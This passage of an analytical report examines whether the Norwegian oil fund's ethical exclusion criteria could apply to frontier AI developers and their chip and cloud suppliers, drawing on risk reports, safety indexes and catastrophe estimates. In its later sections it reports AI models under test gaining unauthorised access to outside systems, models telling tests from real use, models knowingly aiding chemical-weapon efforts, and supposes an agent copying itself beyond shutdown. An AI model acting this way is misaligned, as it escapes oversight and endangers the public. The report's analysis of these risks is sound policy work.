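Critics mostly object to the loss of openness and independence. The trade union confederation LO calls the suspension the most extensive change to the framework since 2004. Its report cites warnings from former leaders of the Council, experts and campaigners that the change could weaken independent assessment and make the fund more political. According to Tollersrud, Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator for the *Financial Times*, thinks weakening the Council invites political interests at home and abroad to put more pressure on Norway. Pressure from abroad could instead fall, because foreign governments can't easily protest against advice they never see. But they may put pressure on the Bank because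 it has more freedom to choose.

Hellestveit's main argument is about companies that were never excluded. She estimates that 90 percent of the companies the Council contacted promised to fix the problem or pull out, and says this effect disappeared when the Council lost its power to recommend exclusion. The official figures suggest that the share is at least possible. The Council contacted about 60 companies a year over eleven years, while the Bank took about 120 measures on its advice, so most contacts led to no measure. But some of those companies probably had too weak a link to any violation, and others may have changed for other reasons.

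She also argues that the ethical rules can't have been very expensive, because the fund grew from about 1,000 billion kroner to 21,000 billion while they were in force. This is weak evidence, because much of that growth came from oil money and rising markets, and the total doesn't show how much more or less the fund would have earned if it had kept the excluded shares. It also can't show the cost of excluding the technology companies, since the fund kept them.

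### The charge of double standards

Supporters of Israel have a different complaint about the old system. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, accuses the fund of applying double standards to Israel.

The record from 2015 to 2025 doesn't support the charge that the Council was concerned only with Israel. On its advice, the fund excluded companies from 22 countries. According to the Council on Ethics, companies tied to the conflicts in Myanmar, the West Bank, Sudan and Ukraine accounted for almost a quarter of the decisions to exclude companies or place them under observation. The charge has more support in 2025, when six of the Council's 13 conduct-based recommendations for exclusion concerned the West Bank. But the Ministry had ordered a review of Israeli investments that August, and campaigners had supplied long lists of companies to check. The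 fund can also exclude only companies it is able to own, so even a much worse war may produce few cases.

A fair test of bias would compare companies with equally close links to equally serious violations in different countries, not just count cases. Hellestveit says the Council could answer American accusations of bias with such comparisons, by pointing to published recommendations in which it had treated Chinese and Indian companies the same. Under the interim guidelines, neither the accusers nor the defenders can check new cases, and the committee's proposal would let them see only those that end in exclusion.

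### What happens next

On the day the report came out, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre confirmed that a public consultation would be followed by a government proposal and a decision, according to Norway's News in English. The new framework is planned for 2027, and the interim guidelines were still in force as of early December 2026.

The parties that voted for the suspension could pass the committee's proposals without the left. But the Greens and the Socialist Left, Labour's budget partners, reject the report, so the government has a reason to drop or soften some of it. The nuclear exception has drawn most of the anger so far. The proposals on generic products, size and retaliation have attracted less attention but would matter more for technology companies.

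## Which of the fund's criteria could cover a frontier AI developer?

The fund's conduct-based criteria could cover a frontier AI developer that helps a state track down dissidents or commit abuses in war. They fit less well with the risk that a model causes a disaster by accident or that people lose control of it, because none of the norms they name addresses those risks. The product-based criteria hardly apply to general-purpose AI.

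### What the fund owns

The fund's latest published list of holdings, as of 30 June 2026, includes two frontier developers: Alphabet, which makes the Gemini models, and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI and its Grok models. The fund held 0.05 percent of SpaceX, according to Daily Maverick's *Norway wealth fund holds $1.2 bln stake in SpaceX* (2026). Figures in 金融界's *挪威主权财富基金披露持有12.2亿美元SpaceX股份* (2026) show that it has much more money in companies that supply AI developers.

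| Company | Part in frontier AI | Fund's stake | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Develops Gemini, sells computing power | 1.17% | $50 billion |
| SpaceX | Develops Grok through xAI | 0.05% | $1.2 billion |
| Microsoft | Sells computing power, part-owner of OpenAI | 1.27% | $35 billion |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | 1.28% | $62 billion |
| TSMC | Manufactures chips for Nvidia and others | 1.7% | $34 billion |

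The fund's SpaceX stake is probably so small because few of the company's shares are for sale. The 0.05 percent stake is worth 1.2 billion dollars, which values SpaceX at about 2.4 trillion dollars, but the company sold only 75 billion dollars' worth of shares when it went public in June. Before the listing, the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said the fund would probably have to buy a little because it follows global indexes closely (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Nicolai Tangen*). The deputy chief executive, Trond Grande, later explained that the fund had kept roughly to its index weights (鲍, *挪威主权基金半年赚了1840亿美元，持股SpaceX价值超12亿美元*).

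The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which went public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record 81.3 billion dollars, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. When trading opened, the company was worth more than 2 trillion dollars, making it the sixth most valuable listed company in the world, according to ABC Nyheter's *Historisk børsdebut for KI-giganten Anthropic* (2026). The fund has not published a list of holdings since then, so outsiders don't know whether it has bought shares in Anthropic. If it bought a percentage of the 980 million shares on offer equal to its stake in Nvidia, it would own about 12.5 million shares, worth 1.2 billion dollars at the first day's closing price.

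OpenAI is still unlisted, but it filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Almost all the shares the fund buys are listed. Its mandate has let it invest in companies whose boards plan a listing, as it did with Formula One in 2012, but for now its main link to OpenAI is through Microsoft.

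Exclusion applies to a whole company, so to avoid investing in Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, the fund would have to sell its shares in Alphabet, which also owns Google's search engine and YouTube. Anthropic, which an investment adviser quoted by ABC Nyheter called a "one-trick pony", is a simpler case because it does little besides AI.

### Is a general-purpose model a weapon?

The weapons rule depends on a product's normal use, and people normally use Claude or Gemini to write code, answer questions and summarise documents. Someone might use such a model to help make a biological weapon, but the rule deliberately leaves out misuse. The model would hardly be a key component either, because for cluster munitions the Council on Ethics looked for parts that manufacturers had designed for the weapon, and developers design these models for a wide range of uses.

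A better argument for the product route compares a model's failures to duds, the bomblets that fail to explode. Manufacturers don't intend duds, but the Council counted them against cluster munitions because they are a predictable result of using the weapon normally. If a model sometimes deceives its users or ignores their instructions, those failures are arguably part of its normal use too.

However, the Council had failure rates for bomblets, and any dud could kill the person who picked it up. Most failures of an AI model do little damage, and nobody knows how often a catastrophic one would happen. The argument would also justify excluding carmakers and drug companies, whose products fail predictably too. Investors accept those failures because the products are useful, whereas a cluster munition has no use except as a weapon.

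The fund also excludes tobacco and cannabis producers, so its product exclusions aren't limited to weapons. In principle, politicians could add frontier AI models to the excluded products, but they would need broad agreement that nobody should make such models, however carefully. Norwegians may agree that the models are risky, but that is a much weaker objection than the one to tobacco.

### The proposal on autonomous weapons

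The product route is more promising for weapons that use AI. In 2018 the Council's chair, Johan H. Andresen, said that weapons guided by AI raised ethical challenges, according to Bloomberg's *AI Raises Alarm at World's Biggest Wealth Fund's Ethics Watchdog*. He said humans made the decisions in everything the Council had looked at until then, "so both people and companies can be held responsible". He expected many other applications of AI to raise the same problem. He thought the Council might pick out a few companies for observation, to signal that it saw an ethical risk in the area.

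Two years later the Mestad Committee proposed expanding the list to include lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without meaningful human control. Its main argument was also about responsibility. Even if such weapons become good enough at telling soldiers from civilians, the committee said, they would still erode the accountability that the law of war depends on. If an autonomous drone killed a family by mistake, for example, the commander would not have chosen the target, the programmer could not have foreseen the error, and a court could not try the drone.

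This objection differs from the one to cluster munitions because it would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. According to Forsvarsdepartementet's *Høring NOU 2020* (2020), the response from Norway's Ministry of Defence, the committee linked the objection to the "Martens clause", a passage in the treaties on the law of war that appeals to the public conscience where no specific rule exists. The committee also feared that machines would not recognise an attempt to surrender and that states would use force more readily.

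The Ministry of Defence did not support the proposal. It expected Norway's own armed forces to consider such technology, and worried that people would take an exclusion as a reason for Norway not to buy it. It pointed out that automation can reduce human error and save civilian lives. Norwegian companies already had weapons that used AI to select targets, and an exclusion could hurt them through their foreign partners, although the Ministry gave this less weight. It wanted to wait to see how the technology and the ethical debate developed.

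An ethics council that advises the Norwegian defence sector made a stronger case against the proposal in an annex to the Ministry's letter. It said the committee had not defined "autonomous" clearly enough to separate these weapons from automatic ones armies already use, where someone is responsible for building the weapon and someone for using it. It argued that nobody could know whether fully autonomous "killer robots" would be worse than people at sparing civilians, because they did not yet exist. The council agreed that it would be very hard to accept a machine making life-and-death decisions for reasons no human could understand, but said the same problem would arise if a hospital let an AI system decide which patients to offer an experimental treatment.

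The criticism of the definition is convincing. An anti-missile gun that fires by itself at anything approaching a ship is autonomous in some sense, and few people want to ban it. The medical comparison is weaker. A hospital uses such a system to help its patients, and they, unlike the target of a drone, can refuse treatment or complain to a doctor who can overrule it.

The 2021 revision added makers of nuclear submarines to the exclusions but left out autonomous weapons, probably in part because of the objections from the defence sector. The list in the Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* (2022) may not be exhaustive, since it begins with "such weapons include", and the Mestad Committee wanted it to leave room for other weapons. The Council could therefore try to argue that an autonomous weapon fails the general test, though this would be a bold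 reading because the government had considered these weapons and not added them. The Council would lose this argument if politicians limited the rule to weapons that a treaty prohibits, as Norsk Folkehjelp says the Gjedrem Committee wants.

Adding autonomous weapons to the list could have large effects, because the weapons rule sets no minimum share of revenue. A developer that built the targeting system for an autonomous drone would probably be making a key component, so one such contract could be enough to exclude Alphabet. The case would be harder to judge if a drone manufacturer had used a developer's standard model to recognise vehicles, because the Council would have to decide whether a product with everyday civilian uses can be a key component of a weapon.

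### Surveillance and war

A developer is more likely to fall under the conduct-based criteria because of how its customers use its models. The Mestad Committee mentioned the misuse of surveillance technology as a new problem, but thought the existing criteria were broad enough to cover it. It also proposed deleting the examples from the human rights criterion to make clear that the criterion covers every kind of human right. The exclusions of Hikvision and Cognyte have since confirmed that selling surveillance technology can count as contributing to human rights violations.

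A security service that has intercepted millions of private messages could use an AI model to list everyone who has criticised the president, a job that once needed hundreds of officers. If the service opened an ordinary account under a false name, the developer's connection to the arrests that followed would be weak. But if the developer's engineers adapted the model to the intercepted messages, trained the officers and renewed the contract after the UN had reported torture, the case would be much like Cognyte's. It might even be clearer, because the Council would know what the system was for.

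The criterion on individuals' rights in war works in the same way. A developer could contribute to serious violations by tuning a model to choose targets for an army that repeatedly bombs homes. The exclusion of Caterpillar shows that even a generic product can be enough if the abuses are serious and foreseeable. The Gjedrem Committee's proposal on generic products would help a developer that sells everyone the same model, but perhaps not one that adapts it for an army.

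An AI model is an unusual generic product, however, because the developer often keeps control of it after the sale, whereas Caterpillar can't switch off a bulldozer in Gaza. A developer that runs its model on its own or rented servers can monitor accounts for misuse and close them, so it has less excuse for not knowing what a customer is doing. But armies may run models on closed networks that the developer can't see. The developer also can't monitor open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It has to consider foreseeable abuse of these models before release because it can't withdraw them afterwards.

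The two criteria on arms sales add little. The one about states at war covers only weapons, and a language model that drafts orders or translates documents isn't a weapon. The Mestad Committee also wanted this criterion to require evidence that the buyer had broken the rules of war systematically and over time. The other criterion also covers "military materiel", which could include software made for an army, but it applies only to sales to a few heavily sanctioned states. It might cover a Chinese developer with Russian military customers, but American sanctions already stop most American developers from making such sales.

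Data centres use a lot of electricity, so the climate criterion might one day apply to an AI developer. Developers can also pay bribes or pollute rivers. In all these cases the fund would treat an AI developer like any other company.

### Accidents and loss of control

The conduct rules can cover accidents. In 2020 Norges Bank excluded the Brazilian mining company Vale after mining-waste dams collapsed at two of its sites. The dams had caused severe environmental damage, which is a ground for exclusion under the guidelines, and there was reason to fear another collapse.

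An AI accident could also fall under the rules if it caused a harm listed in the criteria, for example if a model running a chemical plant made an error that poisoned a river. If an AI agent copied itself onto outside servers and its developer couldn't shut it down, many AI researchers would treat this as an emergency. But the first seven conduct criteria wouldn't clearly cover it if it hadn't led to any deaths, pollution or abuse by a state.

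A disaster that killed many people would be easier to fit under the human rights criterion, because everyone has a right to life. The Council has recommended exclusions over working conditions that damaged workers' health, so it does not require the harm to be intentional. A developer that knew its model could help someone spread a deadly virus, and skipped precautions its competitors took, might be contributing to a human rights violation. But a fatal accident such as a plane crash is not normally a human rights violation in itself, and it matters whether the airline was reckless.

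The last criterion, on "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms", most naturally covers loss of control. The Mestad Committee kept it because future violations might not fit the other criteria. It is harder to say which norm the developer would violate. Norwegians have no long-standing shared norm about keeping AI systems under control, but they probably do share the norm that nobody should expose large numbers of people to grave danger without adequate precautions, since they already apply it to nuclear power stations and drug trials. People can agree on this norm even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

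If the Council relied on this norm, the violation would be the company's recklessness, which may already be happening, rather than the disaster it could lead to. The Council could then examine how the developer tests and secures its models today, without first showing that one of them will escape. It could not entirely avoid the dispute over how dangerous the models are, because the answer affects how much precaution is adequate.

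Applying this open-ended criterion to an AI developer would still be bold. When the Council used it to examine animal welfare in 2025, it was considering suffering that inspectors can see and that many countries' laws already restrict. With AI, the Council would have to persuade Norges Bank that a company had seriously violated a fundamental norm even though no one had yet been hurt.

### How far do chip and cloud companies contribute?

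Suppliers matter to the fund because it has more money invested in Nvidia than in any AI developer. A supplier can contribute to a norm violation only if there is one, so selling chips to a developer is acceptable if the developer's own conduct is acceptable.

If the developer's conduct is unacceptable, the Mestad Committee's reasoning about suppliers to a hydropower dam only partly supports excluding Nvidia. Its chips are essential to most frontier models and hard to replace, which favors exclusion. But Nvidia sells similar chips to thousands of customers for all kinds of computing, and usually can't know how a particular chip will be used.

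Cloud companies are closer. Anthropic has committed to buying nearly 900 billion dollars' worth of computing power from companies including Amazon and Google, according to ABC Nyheter. A supplier with contracts that large knows who the customer is and roughly what the capacity is for. It could make safety tests a condition of the contract, much as a bank can write environmental conditions into a loan for a dam. Amazon and Alphabet have also invested in Anthropic, so they profit as both suppliers and investors.

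A supplier's distance from the abuse along the supply chain also matters. TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, Nvidia sells them to a cloud company, and the cloud company rents computing power to the developer. The cloud company is one step from the developer, Nvidia two and TSMC three. The Council's earlier supply-chain cases mostly involved one or two steps, so by that standard TSMC would be unusually remote and Nvidia borderline. If a customer of the developer commits the abuse, every supplier is one step further from it.

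A very serious and foreseeable violation can make up for a company's weak connection to it. If a cloud company's own engineers warned that a developer was ignoring dangerous test results, and the company kept renting that developer thousands of chips, its connection would be strong enough to take seriously. It is hard to imagine the makers of ordinary chips getting a similar warning about one customer rather than the whole industry.

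The 2027 framework may make suppliers even harder to exclude if the government bases it on the UN's principles on business and human rights, as LO reports it plans to. These principles distinguish companies that contribute to a violation from those that are merely linked to it through a customer or supplier. Under them, a linked company should use whatever influence it has. Chip manufacturers would probably count as merely linked in most cases.

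### Could the Ministry write a new criterion?

The Ministry of Finance can amend the guidelines, and it could model a criterion for frontier AI on the fund's coal rule, which uses measurable thresholds, or on its climate criterion, which requires assessing a company as a whole. According to Tveitdal, the Gjedrem Committee would largely keep the existing climate rules, so both kinds of rule will probably survive the reform.

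| Basis for the rule | Which companies it would cover | Main drafting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, like the coal thresholds | Those that train a model using more than a set amount | The amount of computing is a poor measure of danger |
| Missing safeguards | Those that release powerful models without, for example, independent safety tests | A company can meet the requirements on paper only |
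| Company-wide risk, like the climate criterion | Those whose conduct as a whole puts the public in grave danger | The danger has no unit of measurement |

Computing power is attractive as a criterion because it can be expressed as a number. The European Union uses it in its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But a large AI model may do no harm, whereas every tonne of coal burned adds to global warming. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount they need falls to a third each year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ calculations to train today will take 10²⁵ in two years, so an equally dangerous model will no longer exceed the limit.

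Excluding companies based only on a computing threshold would also treat careful and careless developers alike. An excluded developer could return only by giving up frontier AI, so the rule would amount to a judgement that nobody should develop it. Few Norwegian politicians are likely to support such a rule while the government wants to keep the largest technology companies in the fund.

A rule on missing safeguards would give companies something they can fix. It could require a developer to let outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to protect the model against theft and to have a working way to shut it down. Companies might write impressive policies and ignore them, as the Council has often seen with forced labour. The Council would also need access to confidential tests and staff able to judge them. Otherwise it might have to give up, as it did with PFAS chemicals.

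The climate criterion shows that a rule can cover harm nobody can trace to a single company. But even with measured emissions to rely on, it has led to far fewer exclusions than the coal rule. A similar criterion for AI without any measurements would probably lead to even fewer.

The best draft would have the Council review companies above a computing-power threshold and assess whether their safeguards were good enough. The coal rule works somewhat like this, since a company that crosses a threshold may stay in the fund if it has credible plans. The Ministry could adjust the threshold as the technology changed, and a badly chosen number would do less damage because it would not decide any case by itself.

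The drafters would also have to decide whether the rule covers suppliers. The weapons rule extends to key components, and advanced chips are surely a key component of frontier AI. An equally strict AI rule could therefore exclude Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together from the fund. In June 2026 its shares in the four were worth 181 billion dollars, almost 8 percent of the fund. A conduct-based rule would avoid this result, because the Council would assess each company's contribution separately.

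### What investors already do about AI

So far Norges Bank has relied on active ownership. In a 2023 paper, the fund called on company boards to take AI seriously and warned that it could bring "severe and uncharted risks", according to The Star's *Norway sovereign wealth fund warns of AI risks*. The fund also considered global regulation essential. In 2024 it backed a shareholder proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI, but most shareholders rejected the proposal.

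The fund's votes have even less influence where one person controls a company. Elon Musk has more than 80 percent of the votes in SpaceX, according to The Straits Times' *Norway’s wealth fund holds US$1.2 billion stake in SpaceX* (2026). The fund can ask SpaceX how xAI tests its models, but it can't outvote Musk if it objects to the answer. Musk's control is weaker at Tesla, where the fund owns about 1 percent. It voted against his pay packages there in 2024 and 2025, but shareholders approved both.

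Norges Bank, which manages the fund, also uses Anthropic's Claude to screen companies for ethical problems such as forced labour and corruption. This revives Sigve Tjøtta's question of why owning shares in a company should be wrong if buying its products is not. Norges Bank chose Claude freely, whereas Norway's embassy in South Africa has little choice about where its electricity comes from. Its subscription also pays Anthropic directly, which buying existing shares does not. If Norway ever excluded Anthropic over how it develops its models, the fund's use of Claude for ethical screening would be hard to defend.

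Other pension funds see frontier AI mainly as an opportunity. The Danish fund PKA invested in Anthropic well before the company went public. The shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, which considerably raised the value of PKA's stake, according to B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026).

In 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its shares in Palantir, an American data analysis company, because it feared that Palantir's work for Israel contributed to violations of human rights and the law of war in the occupied Palestinian territories. This is the best-known Norwegian exclusion related to AI, although Palantir builds systems around AI models and is not a frontier developer. The objection, as in the Caterpillar case, was to what a particular customer did with the company's products, and the Norwegian fund's criteria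 handle that kind of case best.

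## Is the risk posed by frontier AI developers unacceptable by the Council's test?

An AI catastrophe could be worse than any harm the Council on Ethics has considered, and some developers have publicly warned that one is possible. But estimates of its probability differ so much that the Council's usual way of weighing a case gives no clear answer. The Council could more easily judge how much care each developer takes, and the evidence from 2026 shows large differences between them. It would also have to distinguish a possible catastrophe from harm that AI is already helping to cause, which it can assess much as it assesses harm involving other companies.

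### Harm that is already happening

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 contributing experts, reports that criminals and state-linked groups actively use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, some in runs that cost less than $50.

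A developer's link to a hacker who misuses its model is usually weak. The hacker breaks the developer's rules and hides from it, so the developer resembles a truck manufacturer with no reason to expect that an army will misuse its trucks. The link is closer if the developer knows its safeguards are poor, or lets anyone download a model that is good at hacking.

There is less public evidence on surveillance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in long test conversations about tracking and surveillance. This result is a reason to ask the company questions, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the model to find a dissident. To make a case like the one against Cognyte, the Council would need evidence of sales to security services with a record of abuse.

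Military use comes closest to the Council's earlier cases. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military use of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He also said the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

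One strike with an unclear link to the model would probably not be enough to exclude the developer. But not knowing the model's role is a weak defense for a company that sells to an army at war. If investigators documented more such strikes and the developer renewed its contract without finding out what its model did, the case would begin to resemble Caterpillar's.

The Council could weigh any of these harms without believing that AI could escape human control. Military contracts might be grounds for excluding a developer even if it posed no catastrophic risk. The risk of catastrophe might also be unacceptable for a developer that has no such contracts.

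### How likely is a catastrophe?

The most extreme danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this. The systems must be capable of undermining human control and tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they can do damage. Some experts think this could plausibly end in human extinction. Others expect that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The review calls loss of control a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

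It also concluded that existing systems could not yet cause such a disaster, but its evidence ends in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they make one part of the feared scenario less hypothetical.

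Two older studies give numerical estimates of the danger, while Anthropic rates its own models in words. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, compared the forecasts of specialists in AI risk with those of "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

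| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | Median of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording |
| AI risk specialists, 2022 | AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median of 12 percent |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | Median of about 2 percent |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Its models' own actions contribute significantly to a catastrophe | "Very low but not negligible" |
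| Anthropic, since August 2026 | Its models cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions | "Low" |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The surveys ask about AI from any company over many decades, including systems not yet invented, while Anthropic is describing its own existing models. Someone could accept both that AI has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity and that the models of 2026 pose a low risk.

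The fund's question falls between the two, because it concerns what one company is likely to do over the next few years, with models it hasn't yet trained. Neither the surveys nor the ratings cover that. The surveys also predate the models that broke into real systems, and their respondents may be biased. People who specialise in AI risk probably chose the field because they were worried, while researchers who build AI have reasons to think it safe. In the forecasting study, months of discussion did little to bring the specialists and the superforecasters closer together.

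### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic has raised its risk rating within a year. In April 2026 it rated the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and admitted that these reflected a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models". In August it raised the rating for misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

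The rating depends on a chain of judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company has failed to notice. If a model did have it, the company thinks its other safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. In ordinary English, those words could mean a 5 percent chance of such a model and a 60 percent chance that the safeguards work, which leaves a 2 percent chance that such a model exists and the safeguards fail. They could also mean 0.1 percent and 80 percent, which leaves 0.02 percent, a risk one hundred times smaller.

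Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents closely, says Anthropic gathers a lot of data but that its ratings are "a function of vibes". He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. He disagrees about automated research, where he thinks the company has already crossed one of its own thresholds.

The August report's ratings also cover only misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that this is not an exhaustive list of the dangers. A low rating for misalignment does not cover how an army uses a model that works as intended.

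Outside reviewers have not settled the matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying only on the company's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Another group's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with the company's finding on chemical and biological weapons but judged that this level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

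The Council is used to information it can't verify, but AI models add a difficulty because they increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for most products.

### Can a developer be excused for lacking control?

The Graver Committee excused investors for harm that nobody could have anticipated and for circumstances a company had no significant control over. Developers can hardly use the first excuse. In February 2026 Anthropic warned that in some tests its models had knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts to develop chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Six months later Anthropic published 186 pages on how its models might contribute to a catastrophe. Such warnings don't specify when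 or where a disaster might happen or who would die, but the fund excluded Cognyte without knowing who its victims would be.

The harm would be just as foreseeable if a developer had published no warnings, so treating its warnings as evidence doesn't punish honesty. The international review describes the danger in detail, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI are all among its reviewers. A developer could be unaware of the problem only by choosing not to look.

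The second excuse, lack of control, leads to a paradox. People most fear that a developer will lose control of its model, but this excuse would be stronger the less control the developer had.

A natural reply is that developers can control whether they build something they may be unable to control. Someone who keeps a tiger in a flat can't defend themselves by saying that tigers are hard to control. However, this reasoning could make companies responsible for too much. A mining company also chooses to operate in a brutal state, and the Graver Committee did not hold it responsible for every abuse there.

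The two cases differ because the developer creates the dangerous model, whereas the brutal regime would exist without the mine. A better comparison is a dam that holds back mining waste. Its owner can't stop the mud once the dam breaks, but does decide whether to build it, how strong to make it and whether to tolerate cracks. The fund excluded Vale after its dams collapsed, and did not treat the company's inability to stop the mud as a defence.

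Developers also have more control than the paradox suggests. They decide how to train a model, what it can access, who may use it and when to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents in the company's tests partly to poor operational security, which the company could have prevented. It also cites flaws in the models' behaviour, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Developers can't fully predict or prevent such flaws, but they can keep a model with known flaws off the open internet.

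So the second excuse should cover only harm that a developer could not have avoided by taking more care or by waiting, which is a small category. But this doesn't mean that every developer is guilty of something, because people accept some dangers that nobody fully controls, such as those of air travel, if the precautions are good enough.

### Which developers take the most care?

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine developers from A to F on 37 indicators. "Existential safety" covers a developer's plans for preventing a catastrophe as AI becomes much more capable.

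| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D− |
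| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D− |

The detailed findings would be more useful to the Council than the grades. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. OpenAI did well on outside testing, but its leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published full safety frameworks.

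The institute is not a neutral judge, because it grades companies partly on whether they answered its own survey and whether they endorsed a statement on superintelligence that it had organised. The experts relied mostly on public information, which they could not verify, and they could not assess how well companies protect their models against theft. The ranking is probably more reliable than the individual grades, because all nine companies faced the same questions. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents in their tests.

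Even the leaders have weakened their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His reading is harsh, but the new policies do make it easier for a company to continue when it once promised to stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

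AI developers don't always carry out their written policies either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic discovered its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors over eleven months. The company then revised its February assessment of that risk for the worse. The failure counts against the company's precautions, although the company was open in publishing it.

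Most of the damaging evidence about frontier AI concerns Anthropic, largely because Anthropic publishes so much. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August report even covers an unreleased internal model that did considerably better than its public models on a test of whether a model could replace the company's researchers. If the Council simply counted known failures, the most open company would look worst. The Mestad Committee's rule that silence can count against a company helps correct this. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, though xAI had answered every earlier one.

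New laws will make companies easier to compare. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a news item by The Paypers.

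These laws guarantee the Council a minimum of information from the companies they cover, and a breach would be strong evidence of poor practice. But the laws mainly regulate disclosure. A developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, and incident reports go to state officials, not investors.

### Ten million deaths

Suppose a developer's models could cause a disaster that kills ten million people. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected number of deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, is 100,000. If the chance is 0.001 percent, it is 100:

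$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100{,}000$$

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 100$$

By comparison, about 500 people are thought to live in isolation on the island with the nickel mine that led to Eramet's exclusion. If all of them came into contact with outsiders and a third to a half died, as has happened elsewhere, that would be about 170 to 250 deaths. The AI developer would cause fewer expected deaths than that at the lower probability, and at least 400 times as many at the higher one.

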